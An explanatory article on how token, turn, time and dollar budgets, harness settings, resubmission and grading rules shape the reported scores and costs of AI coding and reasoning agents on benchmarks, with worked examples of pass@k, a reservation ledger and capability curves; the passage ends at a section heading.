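# Token budgets and complete cost accounting in frontier AI evaluations

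## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an answer passes. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and governments use them to judge what the model can do. Many of the tasks are now too long for a single reply, so the benchmark tests an agent, a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. The score is usually reported under the model's name alone, but it also depends on the software around the model, the tests that grade the answers, and the budget, which is the limit on the tokens, tool calls, time or money the agent may use on one task.

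### One task, from prompt to graded patch

Coding tasks make it easy to see that a score depends on more than the model. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a real bug report or feature request, averaging about 195 words, and the project's whole codebase, averaging 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The human developers' patches changed about 33 lines, so most of the work is finding where to make the change.

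In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models working on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. They traced in detail one run of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a task from the Python library Astropy.

A model by itself only produces text and cannot open a file. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its prompts and tools and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's coding harness, and most other harnesses follow a similar loop. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the task itself. Software then converts the prompt into input tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a fragment of one. The model replies with output tokens, which form either a final answer or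 a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

The Astropy run repeated this loop 31 times. In round 1 the model planned. In round 10 it read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and in round 17 it wrote another script for debugging. It ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and in round 28 it also cleaned up its temporary files. In round 31 it summarised the fix and ended the run by calling a tool named "finish". In Codex, a reply without a tool call has the same effect. Across all the Sonnet 4.5 runs, about 30% of rounds went on exploring the code and 34% on editing and debugging it. An agent usually tries another edit when one fails a test, and a harness often retries a request to the model if it times out.

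Some of the output never appears in the transcript. Many models generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before or between visible replies. OpenAI hides these tokens from developers but still bills for them, and they take up space in the context window, according to its API guide *Reasoning models*. In an example from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a 300-token answer after 3,000 reasoning tokens counts as roughly 3,300 output tokens.

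Input tokens outnumber output tokens because the harness resends the conversation in every round. Suppose the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000. The fiftieth call then has 108,000 input tokens, which include all the distinct input in the run. The fifty calls together have 2.95 million input tokens, or 50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49). Providers store their processing of earlier prompts, and if a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, they charge less for the repeated part, which counts as cached input. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that reading cached input was the largest item in every phase of the Sonnet 4.5 runs, in both tokens and dollars.

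Cached tokens still count toward the context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that a model can handle in one call. When a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. A run can therefore use millions of tokens in total, even though no single call could hold them all.

Once the loop ends, the benchmark's software applies the agent's patch to the original code and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, and the agent's patch must also make these tests pass. The second group, with a median of 51 tests per task, checks that existing functions still work. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official protocol as counting a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and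 a run with no valid patch equally as failures. An agent that runs out of tokens one edit short of a correct patch therefore scores zero, as does an agent that never found the right file.

The tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests demand details that the prompt never mentions, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The best models had by then scored 80.3% on the public tasks. If only about 70% of those tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had already stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified because of growing contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks in training.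 For that reason, the data from Bai and colleagues are better evidence of how agents use tokens than of how well they program.

### Where the run stops

A run is one attempt by one model in one harness at one task, from start to finish. An arm is one of the configurations that an evaluator compares, consisting of a model, a harness, a budget and all other settings. An arm's pass rate is the share of its runs or tasks that meet the benchmark's success criterion.

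In a hypothetical arm with ten tasks and one run per task, four runs produce a passing patch before using 1 million tokens. Two more need 1.6 million and 2.8 million tokens, and the other four never produce one. With the same model, prompts and tasks, the reported pass rate is 40% if the evaluator stops every run at 1 million tokens and 60% if the limit is 3 million.

The example assumes that the agent works the same way under both limits until the harness cuts it off, which may not hold if the prompt mentions the limit. But token limits do affect scores. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), coding agents resolved between 63.0% and 82.4% of their tasks depending on the token cap. The experimenters chose caps tight enough to constrain the agents, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about evaluations with generous limits. The results do show that an agent can fail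 a task because of the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about current benchmarks in general, many of which still stop agents early.

An evaluator can also spend more by letting the agent try again. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counting the c attempts that pass. For each task they compute

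pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains only failures. With five attempts, two passes and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain no pass, and the estimate is 0.7. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.64 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

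"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that the model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Both figures describe the same model, but the second takes a hundred times as many samples and assumes someone can pick out the right one. Results for a further-trained version, Codex-S, show how much this selection matters. At least one of its hundred samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but submitting the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

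### Equal scores at unequal cost

Suppose two hypothetical arms each attempt ten tasks and pass six. In the first, each passing run costs $0.50 and each failing run stops at $0.75, for a total of $6. In the second, each passing run costs $2 and each failing run continues until it hits a $12 cap, for a total of $60. Both arms have a pass rate of 60%, but the mean cost (total spending divided by the number of runs) is $0.60 in the first and $6 in the second. The cost per success (total spending divided by the number of passing runs) is $1 in the first and $10 in the second. Failing runs, which add nothing to the score, account for $45 of the $54 difference in total spending.

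Real agents differ in the same way, though not always by as much. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that all eight models failed with 230 that all eight solved. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than half a million tokens more on a shared failure than on a shared success, while Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suspect that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve. Cost also depends on the harness. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold across harnesses with the same model. Chance matters too, even with the same model and task. When Bai and colleagues repeated a task four times with one model, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the token counts differed thirtyfold.

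Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and the more expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This is compatible with the token-cap experiment, where agents solved more tasks with a larger budget. Bai and colleagues sorted runs by what they happened to cost, and a run that is going badly tends to go on for longer, whereas the cap experiment changed how many tokens agents could use. A higher limit can let some runs succeed even if the longest runs are generally the ones going badly.

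### Elicitation and its price

Budget is one part of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model to show what it can do. Elicitation also includes tools, prompts, feedback and further training. The focus here is budget, though it is hard to separate from the other parts because a better prompt or harness often works by using more tokens.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed the techniques then available and estimated their compute-equivalent gains. A technique has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's performance as much as training with five times the compute would. Most of the techniques scored above 5 and some above 20, while any extra training they needed typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The estimates are rough, and each applies to a particular benchmark.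 Davidson and colleagues derived them from other people's results and were not very confident in any single one.

The running costs varied far more. Teaching a model to use a calculator and a search engine produced a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks and did not raise the cost of each use. Generating 100 candidate solutions and having a second model choose among them produced a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the cost per problem. LATS, an agent that explores several lines of solution in parallel, produced a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, the set of 164 short problems from the Codex work, at about 80 times the cost.

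A year later Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, asked what such agents achieve once cost is in view. They reran LATS and two other published designs on HumanEval: Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its errors before trying again, and LDB, which debugs the failing code. Beside them they put three baselines with hardly any design at all. "Retry" calls the model up to five times until its code passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the randomness of the output. "Escalation" begins with a cheap model and moves to dearer ones after each failure. In the journal version of 2025, Kapoor and colleagues report these averages over five repetitions, with the cost of all 164 problems together:

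| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation (four models) | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best of the elaborate agents at well under half the cost, while LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. LATS raised the weaker GPT-3.5's score from 73.9% to 80.4%, but it also raised the cost from $0.05 to $9.49. GPT-4 alone was cheaper and more accurate than GPT-3.5 with LATS.

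Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluations must control for cost even when expense is not a concern. Repeated attempts alone can raise accuracy, so a more expensive agent's higher score may not come from its design. The argument seems right, but the table supports it only for easy problems that come with example tests, where retrying works best. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether planning and reflection are worth their cost on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

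Token budgets have grown a good deal since SWE-agent, an early harness for SWE-bench, capped each task at $4, or some hundreds of thousands of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run in their main experiment. Public comparisons such as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) now list cost beside accuracy.

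For any score, a reader can ask both how much the evaluators allowed the agent to spend and how much it spent, since neither amount determines the other. Runs with a $4 cap may cost only 40 cents each, and an average cost of 40 cents does not show how many runs hit the cap.

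## Setting and enforcing a budget

An evaluator has to choose whether to count tokens, turns, tool calls, time or money before setting an agent's budget for a task. The choice determines which kind of agent reaches its limit first.

### What to count

A total-token limit, the broadest kind, counts all the input and output of a run. McFadyen and colleagues set their budgets this way. Most of the total is resent input, so the limit favours agents that finish in few rounds and keep their conversations short. An output-token limit counts only what the model generates, including its reasoning, so it favours agents that read a lot and write little. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, describes both options and a weighted one, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. Inspect includes cached tokens in the weighted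 input, whereas the agent platform Guild excludes them from its token budget.

The same token limit can therefore allow very different amounts of work. The run in the earlier example starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per round. If 500 of those 2,000 are output, a limit of 1 million tokens stops the run after 27 calls when every token counts fully, and after 93 when each input token counts as a tenth of a token. If only output counts, the limit would allow 2,000 calls, but the context window would fill up long before that.

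Some providers also let users set a number of reasoning tokens for each call. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this number as a maximum that the model might not reach, while *Extended thinking* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, calls it a target rather than a strict limit. The setting does not cap a whole run, because the agent can make another call. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call within a far larger limit for the whole run.

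A turn is one reply from the model. Turn limits favour models that do a lot in each reply, for example by reasoning at length or requesting several tool calls at once. A message limit is stricter than a turn limit of the same number because it also counts prompts and tool results. A limit on tool calls doesn't restrict reasoning, and it counts listing a folder the same as running an hour-long script. None of these limits fixes the number of tokens, because each turn resends the conversation so far, which keeps getting longer.

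McFadyen and colleagues converted published turn and time limits into tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have stopped them. Published limits for SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250 turns. This fivefold range corresponded to about a 34-fold range in tokens, from 473,000 to 16 million. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. That is about a twentyfold range, but token use varied only about eightfold, from 0.9 to 7.3 million, probably in part because many runs finish early.

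The conversion from messages to tokens also depends on the model. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents an offline archive of earlier papers and a limit of 15, 30 or 50 messages to predict outcomes such as which of four papers would collect the most citations. Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 2.6 million, 8.2 million and 15.0 million tokens at the three limits, so doubling the limit from 15 to 30 more than tripled its token use. Token use also rose disproportionately for the two other Claude models. GPT-5.1 used 11% fewer tokens at 30 messages than at 15, yet its accuracy in runs with a structured prompt rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. At the 30-message limit, Claude Opus 4.5 used seven times as many tokens as GPT-5.1.

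Time limits favour fast models and lightly loaded servers. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly under heavy traffic, but Anthropic has not measured the effect. Inspect has a working-time limit that excludes waits, such as those for retries after hitting a provider's rate limit. Inspect can undercount working time, so its documentation advises setting an ordinary time limit as well.

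A dollar limit comes closest to what a buyer cares about and reflects the discount for cached input. But it favours cheap models, and a price cut lets a model use more tokens under the same limit. Inspect computes dollars from a price list that the evaluator supplies, so the same limit can also allow different amounts of usage in two evaluations with different lists.

An evaluator can rely mainly on one limit to stop runs and set the others loosely as backstops, for instance a token limit plus a generous time limit in case a command hangs. Readers then need to know all of the limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 benchmark papers, model reports, leaderboards and similar sources, and found that 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn limit. Readers can't tell whether the evaluators in these cases set no limit or didn't report it.

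### Other settings that act as a budget

An agent that outgrows its context window has to stop even if it has tokens left in its budget. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a run ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues avoided the context limit with compaction, which summarised earlier turns when the conversation reached 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models.

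The context size at which a harness shortens the conversation also affects cost and speed. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) tested a related method that removes old material instead of summarising it. Costs were up to three times lower with a limit of around 50,000 tokens than with one above 120,000, and accuracy did not measurably fall. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent went back to code that the harness had removed from its context. The lower limit would therefore help an agent on a dollar budget but could hurt it under a time limit.

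Evaluators also choose whether to use a budget of B tokens serially, in one long run, or in parallel, in k independent runs of B/k tokens each. With parallel runs, they usually count the task as passed if any run passes. Parallel runs give the agent fresh starts, but they don't help if a single attempt needs more than B/k tokens. For example, an agent that needs 1.6 million tokens to fix a bug can succeed in one run of 10 million tokens but will fail in all ten runs of 1 million.

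Resubmission lets an agent submit more than one answer in a single run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions. Half of their runs used oracle feedback, where the harness reports whether each submission is correct and ends the run at the first correct one. In the other half, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Resubmission and feedback can both raise scores considerably, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the submission rules. Oracle feedback is most realistic where a user would also have a reliable check, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

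McFadyen and colleagues added a repetition guard to avoid spending tokens on repeated submissions of the same answer. After three or more consecutive submissions with no other tool call between them, a second model judged whether they were equivalent, and the harness ended the run if they were. In the runs without feedback, the guard ended at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, Terminal-Bench, 34.5% of runs ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit alone would have made little difference to most runs on the other four.

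The computer an agent works on also limits how much memory and processing power it can use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six settings for these limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In the strictest setting, that amount was also the maximum, and the system shut down the agent's container (the isolated environment in which it works) as soon as it used more. The loosest setting had no maximum, and its pass rate was 6 percentage points higher than in the strictest.

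Raising the memory limit from the recommended amount to three times that amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. Any change in the pass rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points, because agents could then use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they write any solution code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

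The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a higher shutdown threshold, close enough together that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the recommended amount was close enough. Anthropic also suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism until the setups are known to match.

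Whether the agent knows its budget can also matter. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a standard harness that did not show it its tool-call limit. The agent averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that more searching does not help, even though the agent had hardly searched more.

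Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that the model can use to set priorities and finish before the budget runs out. This budget is advisory, so the evaluator still has to enforce a cap. Models may also differ in how well they use the countdown. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier agents could estimate, during a task, how much more budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35, although five agents are too few to estimate this precisely.

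Two evaluators with identical caps can report different pass rates if they grade interrupted runs differently. Inspect scores whatever output exists when a run reaches the limit, and that output is nearly always marked incorrect. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, likewise grades an over-budget agent on its current state. Unfinished work can pass when the grader examines files rather than a final message, and cancelled runs sometimes contain a correct patch. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which gives agents 16 hours to build a benchmark, tells them to keep their best version saved throughout. An agent that stops refining early gets a final round, within the same 16 hours, to choose what to submit.

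Evaluators also need a rule for runs that crash. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option to score these runs on the state they had reached instead of treating them as missing data. If a model can submit more than one answer in a run, evaluators need to decide which answer counts. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in a run was correct. Scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or only the last submission.

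### A ledger for a hard cap

Many harnesses, including GateTruth, check the budget only between calls, so a single long call can overshoot the limit before the next check. One call to a model with a 200,000-token context window can add up to that many tokens, which is 2% of a 10-million-token budget but 20% of a 1-million-token one. To guarantee that no run exceeds its budget, the harness has to set tokens aside before each call.

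Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, used such a ledger in an experiment with GPT-5.4 mini. They measured budgets in output-equivalent tokens, which weight input by its price relative to output. The model cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so each input token counted as about one sixth of an output token. For a call with P prompt tokens and an output limit of M tokens, the ledger works as follows:

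1. Count the prompt tokens exactly.
2. Calculate the largest possible charge, P/6 + M.
3. Refuse the call if this amount exceeds the remaining budget, and otherwise reserve it.
4. Make the call and read from the usage report how many output tokens, C, the model wrote.
5. Charge P/6 + C and release the unused M − C.

Suppose a run has a budget of 50,000 output-equivalent tokens and has used 30,000. Each prompt token counts as one-sixth of an output token. The next call has 60,000 prompt tokens and an output limit of 8,000, so it reserves 10,000 + 8,000 = 18,000, which fits. The model writes only 3,000 tokens, so the ledger records 13,000 and releases the other 5,000. A tool result then brings the prompt to 66,000 tokens. The following call would have to reserve 11,000 + 8,000 = 19,000, but only 7,000 remain.

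| Step | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 30,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Call approved | 30,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Reply received | 43,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Next call refused | 43,000 | 0 | 7,000 |

The run ends with 7,000 tokens unused. The last call's prompt alone would have exceeded that, but the ledger can also refuse calls that would have fitted. With 15,000 tokens left, it would still refuse the last call, even if the model would again have written only 3,000 tokens, for a total of 14,000. A lower output limit makes such refusals rarer but cuts off long replies, so the output limit should be published with the budget.

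Nolasque and colleagues compared two systems on 1,000 financial questions, with the ledger set to 14 budgets between 250 and 42,000 output-equivalent tokens. One system answered in a single call, while the other planned first, then drafted an answer and checked it. Which system scored better at the small budgets depended on whether its compulsory calls fitted. At 250 tokens both scored zero, because each answer had an output limit of 256 tokens and the ledger had to block the call whatever the prompt. At 1,000 tokens the single call scored 18% and the planning system 0.1%, because its compulsory planning call left too little for an answer. The planning system led by 24% to 20.6% at 1,500 tokens, and by about 44% to 40% at 42,000.

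OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) applies the same method to dollars. The exact price of the input depends on how much of it the provider has cached, which is unknown before the call, so the controller assumes the highest input price that could apply. In OpenAI's example, which uses invented prices, a run has a budget of $0.02. The controller reserves $0.0146 for the first call, which ends up costing $0.01. It then blocks a second call that could cost another $0.0146, because only $0.01 remains.

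The guide turns off automatic retries because the controller would not reserve money for each new attempt. A request that times out may still run on the provider's servers and incur a charge, so the controller keeps the reservation and stops the run. If several workers share a budget, each must check and reserve in a single operation, or two could reserve the same money. The controller covers only model tokens, so a run that uses paid tools such as web search can still exceed its cap.

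### How a cap goes wrong

Most faults leave a recognisable pattern in the logs if the harness saves the token counts, elapsed time and stopping reason of every run.

| Fault | Pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| The cap is too tight for one arm | Runs in that arm pile up at the limit, often with empty or unfinished answers |
| The agent is stuck in a loop | The run reaches the limit after repeating the same searches or commands |
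| Another rule stops runs first | Few runs reach the token limit, and most have a different stopping reason |
| The harness checks too late | Totals exceed the cap by up to one call |
| The container has too little memory | Containers shut down mid-run, mainly on certain tasks |
| The provider is slow or overloaded | Runs reach the time limit with few tokens used |
| A helper agent's limit ends the whole run | The run stops with most of its own budget left |
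| Some calls fall outside the cap | Reported cost exceeds the dollar limit |
| A request times out | A reservation has no matching usage report |
| The agent gives up | Token use is very low, and no limit was reached |

Some of these faults lie in the evaluation software. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a 31 October fix for a bug in Inspect that ended a whole run when one type of agent inside it reached its own limit. Results from before and after such a fix may not be comparable, so the record should include the software version. A reported cost can also exceed the limit by design. Inspect includes calls by a monitor, a second model that watches the agent's work, in the reported cost but does not count them toward the agent's limit.

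In *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick met none of eight objectives and used almost no tokens or time. The agent likely gave up, and a larger budget would probably not have changed the result.

*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) compared direct answers, limited to 8,192 tokens, with an agent limited to 32,768. On two sets of tasks, 363 and 397 of the direct runs used their whole budget and returned an empty answer, compared with 19 and 18 of the agent runs. The harness received the token counts but did not save them, so the analysis had to infer token use from elapsed time. The fastest direct runs to exhaust 8,192 tokens took about 65 seconds, and roughly three quarters of the completed agent runs finished sooner than that. Those agent runs probably used fewer than 8,192 tokens, assuming that none of them generated text faster than the fastest direct run. Even if most agent runs did not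 need the larger budget, we still don't know how the direct runs would have scored with it.

Even when many failed runs end at the limit, the limit may not have caused the failures. An agent that never gives up will end every failed run at the limit, however high it is. Ye and colleagues had a language model classify 1,759 transcripts, of which 28.7% had reached the message limit. It attributed more than half of these unfinished runs to looping, either as the main cause or as the way the agent used up its messages. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) gave agents a fixed number of further actions after compaction, and between 91.6% and 97.7% of the failed attempts used all of them. On its search tasks, however, agents with more actions left were not significantly more accurate.

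## Measuring how the pass rate changes with the budget

To find out how many more runs would have passed under a higher limit, an evaluator needs to measure the pass rate at several budgets, not just count the runs that hit a limit. Together, these pass rates form a capability curve. Running the whole benchmark again at every budget would be expensive, so McFadyen and colleagues gave their agents one large budget and used the logs to work out the results for smaller budgets.

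### From five runs to a curve

The harness counts tokens throughout a run. On a pass/fail benchmark, the evaluator needs to know how many tokens run i had used when it first produced a correct answer. If κ_i is that number and s_i is the run's score (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), the run's score at a budget of t tokens is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve is the average of these step functions over all N runs:

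S(t) = [S_1(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N

Suppose an agent makes five runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. Four first succeed at 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never succeeds. The curve of pass rate against budget rises by 20 percentage points at each of those four token counts.

| Budget (million tokens) | Runs solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
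| 0.9 to 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 to 8 | 3 | 60% |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 80% |

The evaluator has to take the token count at the first success, not at the end of the run. An agent that gets no feedback may solve the task at 0.4 million tokens and continue to 6 million. If the evaluator used the final total, this run would count as a failure at every budget below 6 million.

To see whether the curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues compare the pass rate y at the cap with the pass rate at half the cap:

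slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log10(2), about 0.301, gives the gain per tenfold increase. In the example, the slope is (80 − 60) / 0.301, or about 66 percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues say that a curve has reached a plateau if the slope is below 1 point, which means only that more budget adds little under the protocol they used.

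A plateau can appear only because of where the cap was set. If the cap in the example were 7 million tokens, the pass rate would be 60% both at the cap and at half the cap, so the slope would be zero. Yet another million tokens would have produced a fourth success.

A single run can also change the result of the one-point rule. A slope of 1 point corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, one success in the last doubling adds 0.2 points, which still counts as a plateau, but a second success raises the gain above the limit. With 12 tasks and the same number of runs per task, one success adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. Evaluators who use the rule should therefore publish the number of successes in the last doubling beside the slope.

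S_i never falls after it has risen, so the curve cannot go down, even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This scoring method can therefore show that a budget is too small, but not that it is too large.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks in this experiment were Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and the hard part of HealthBench (in which a second model grades medical advice against doctors' criteria).

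Each model made ten runs per task, five with oracle feedback and five without. With 398 tasks and six models, that comes to almost 24,000 runs. For the two remaining benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier data with five runs per task, all with feedback on success.

They then compared the pass rate at their own caps with the pass rate at the budgets that other evaluators typically use. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest as the baseline. The last column shows the gain in pass rate divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

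| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

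The larger budgets produced substantial gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam and small ones on the other three benchmarks, but the size of the budget increase varied widely. The new cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget on Terminal-Bench, compared with 625 times on HealthBench. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain on Terminal-Bench is much closer to the gain on FrontierMath than to the one on HealthBench. All six models were also still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, whereas on HealthBench they all reached a plateau within the typical 16,000.

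The gain from a higher limit also depends on the current limit. Some published Terminal-Bench limits correspond to about 0.9 million tokens, not 7.3 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So an evaluator who already allows SWE-Bench Pro agents 16 million tokens has little to gain from a higher limit, but one who stops them at 1 million may considerably underestimate what they can do.

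The gains behind these averages also differ widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report the two largest gains as 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. However, this benchmark had only 12 tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

AISI points out that if a curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret. The oldest and newest models both reached a plateau on one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks, a simulated attack on a company network. The oldest was probably stuck near the bottom, whereas the newest had already completed most of the steps.

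A curve can also be flat because the repetition guard ended most runs long before they reached the token limit. A different harness or prompt might then raise the score, even though a higher limit would not.

### Feedback and repeated answers

Part of the benefit of a large budget comes from the chance to submit another answer. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing the share of runs whose first submission was correct with the share that had at least one correct submission by the end. Averaged over both feedback conditions, the difference ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

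Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without. In statistical tests, feedback clearly affected eventual success on these two benchmarks but not on the other three.

The number of useful attempts also depends on the task. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough for 90% of the total gain from resubmission. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took 12 or 13. Terminal-Bench agents needed five submissions with feedback and 14 without, perhaps because an agent told that its answer is wrong can change its approach sooner.

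On HealthBench, resubmission added 14.2 points even though a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing, probably because the answers are short and several attempts fit within the first 16,000 tokens. The two figures also use different scales, since HealthBench awards partial credit but McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above the median of 0.38 as a pass in the resubmission analysis.

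In the main results, a run passes if any of its submissions is correct. This raises scores for the same reason that pass@k rises with k. If each submission had an independent 20% chance of being correct, a run with five submissions would pass 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% of the time. Real submissions are not independent, since the model can build on its earlier work or repeat its mistakes. But an extra submission can never lower a run's score, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

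With oracle feedback, the run ends at the first correct answer, so if any submission is correct, it is the last one. Without feedback, only the grader can identify the correct answer, so a user who receives six different answers and cannot check them does not get the benefit that the score implies.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore took the runs that had no feedback and rescored them by their first or last submission. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had one. This can only be true of the last submission, because the first scored 12.7 points lower than the best. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

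### One long run or ten short ones

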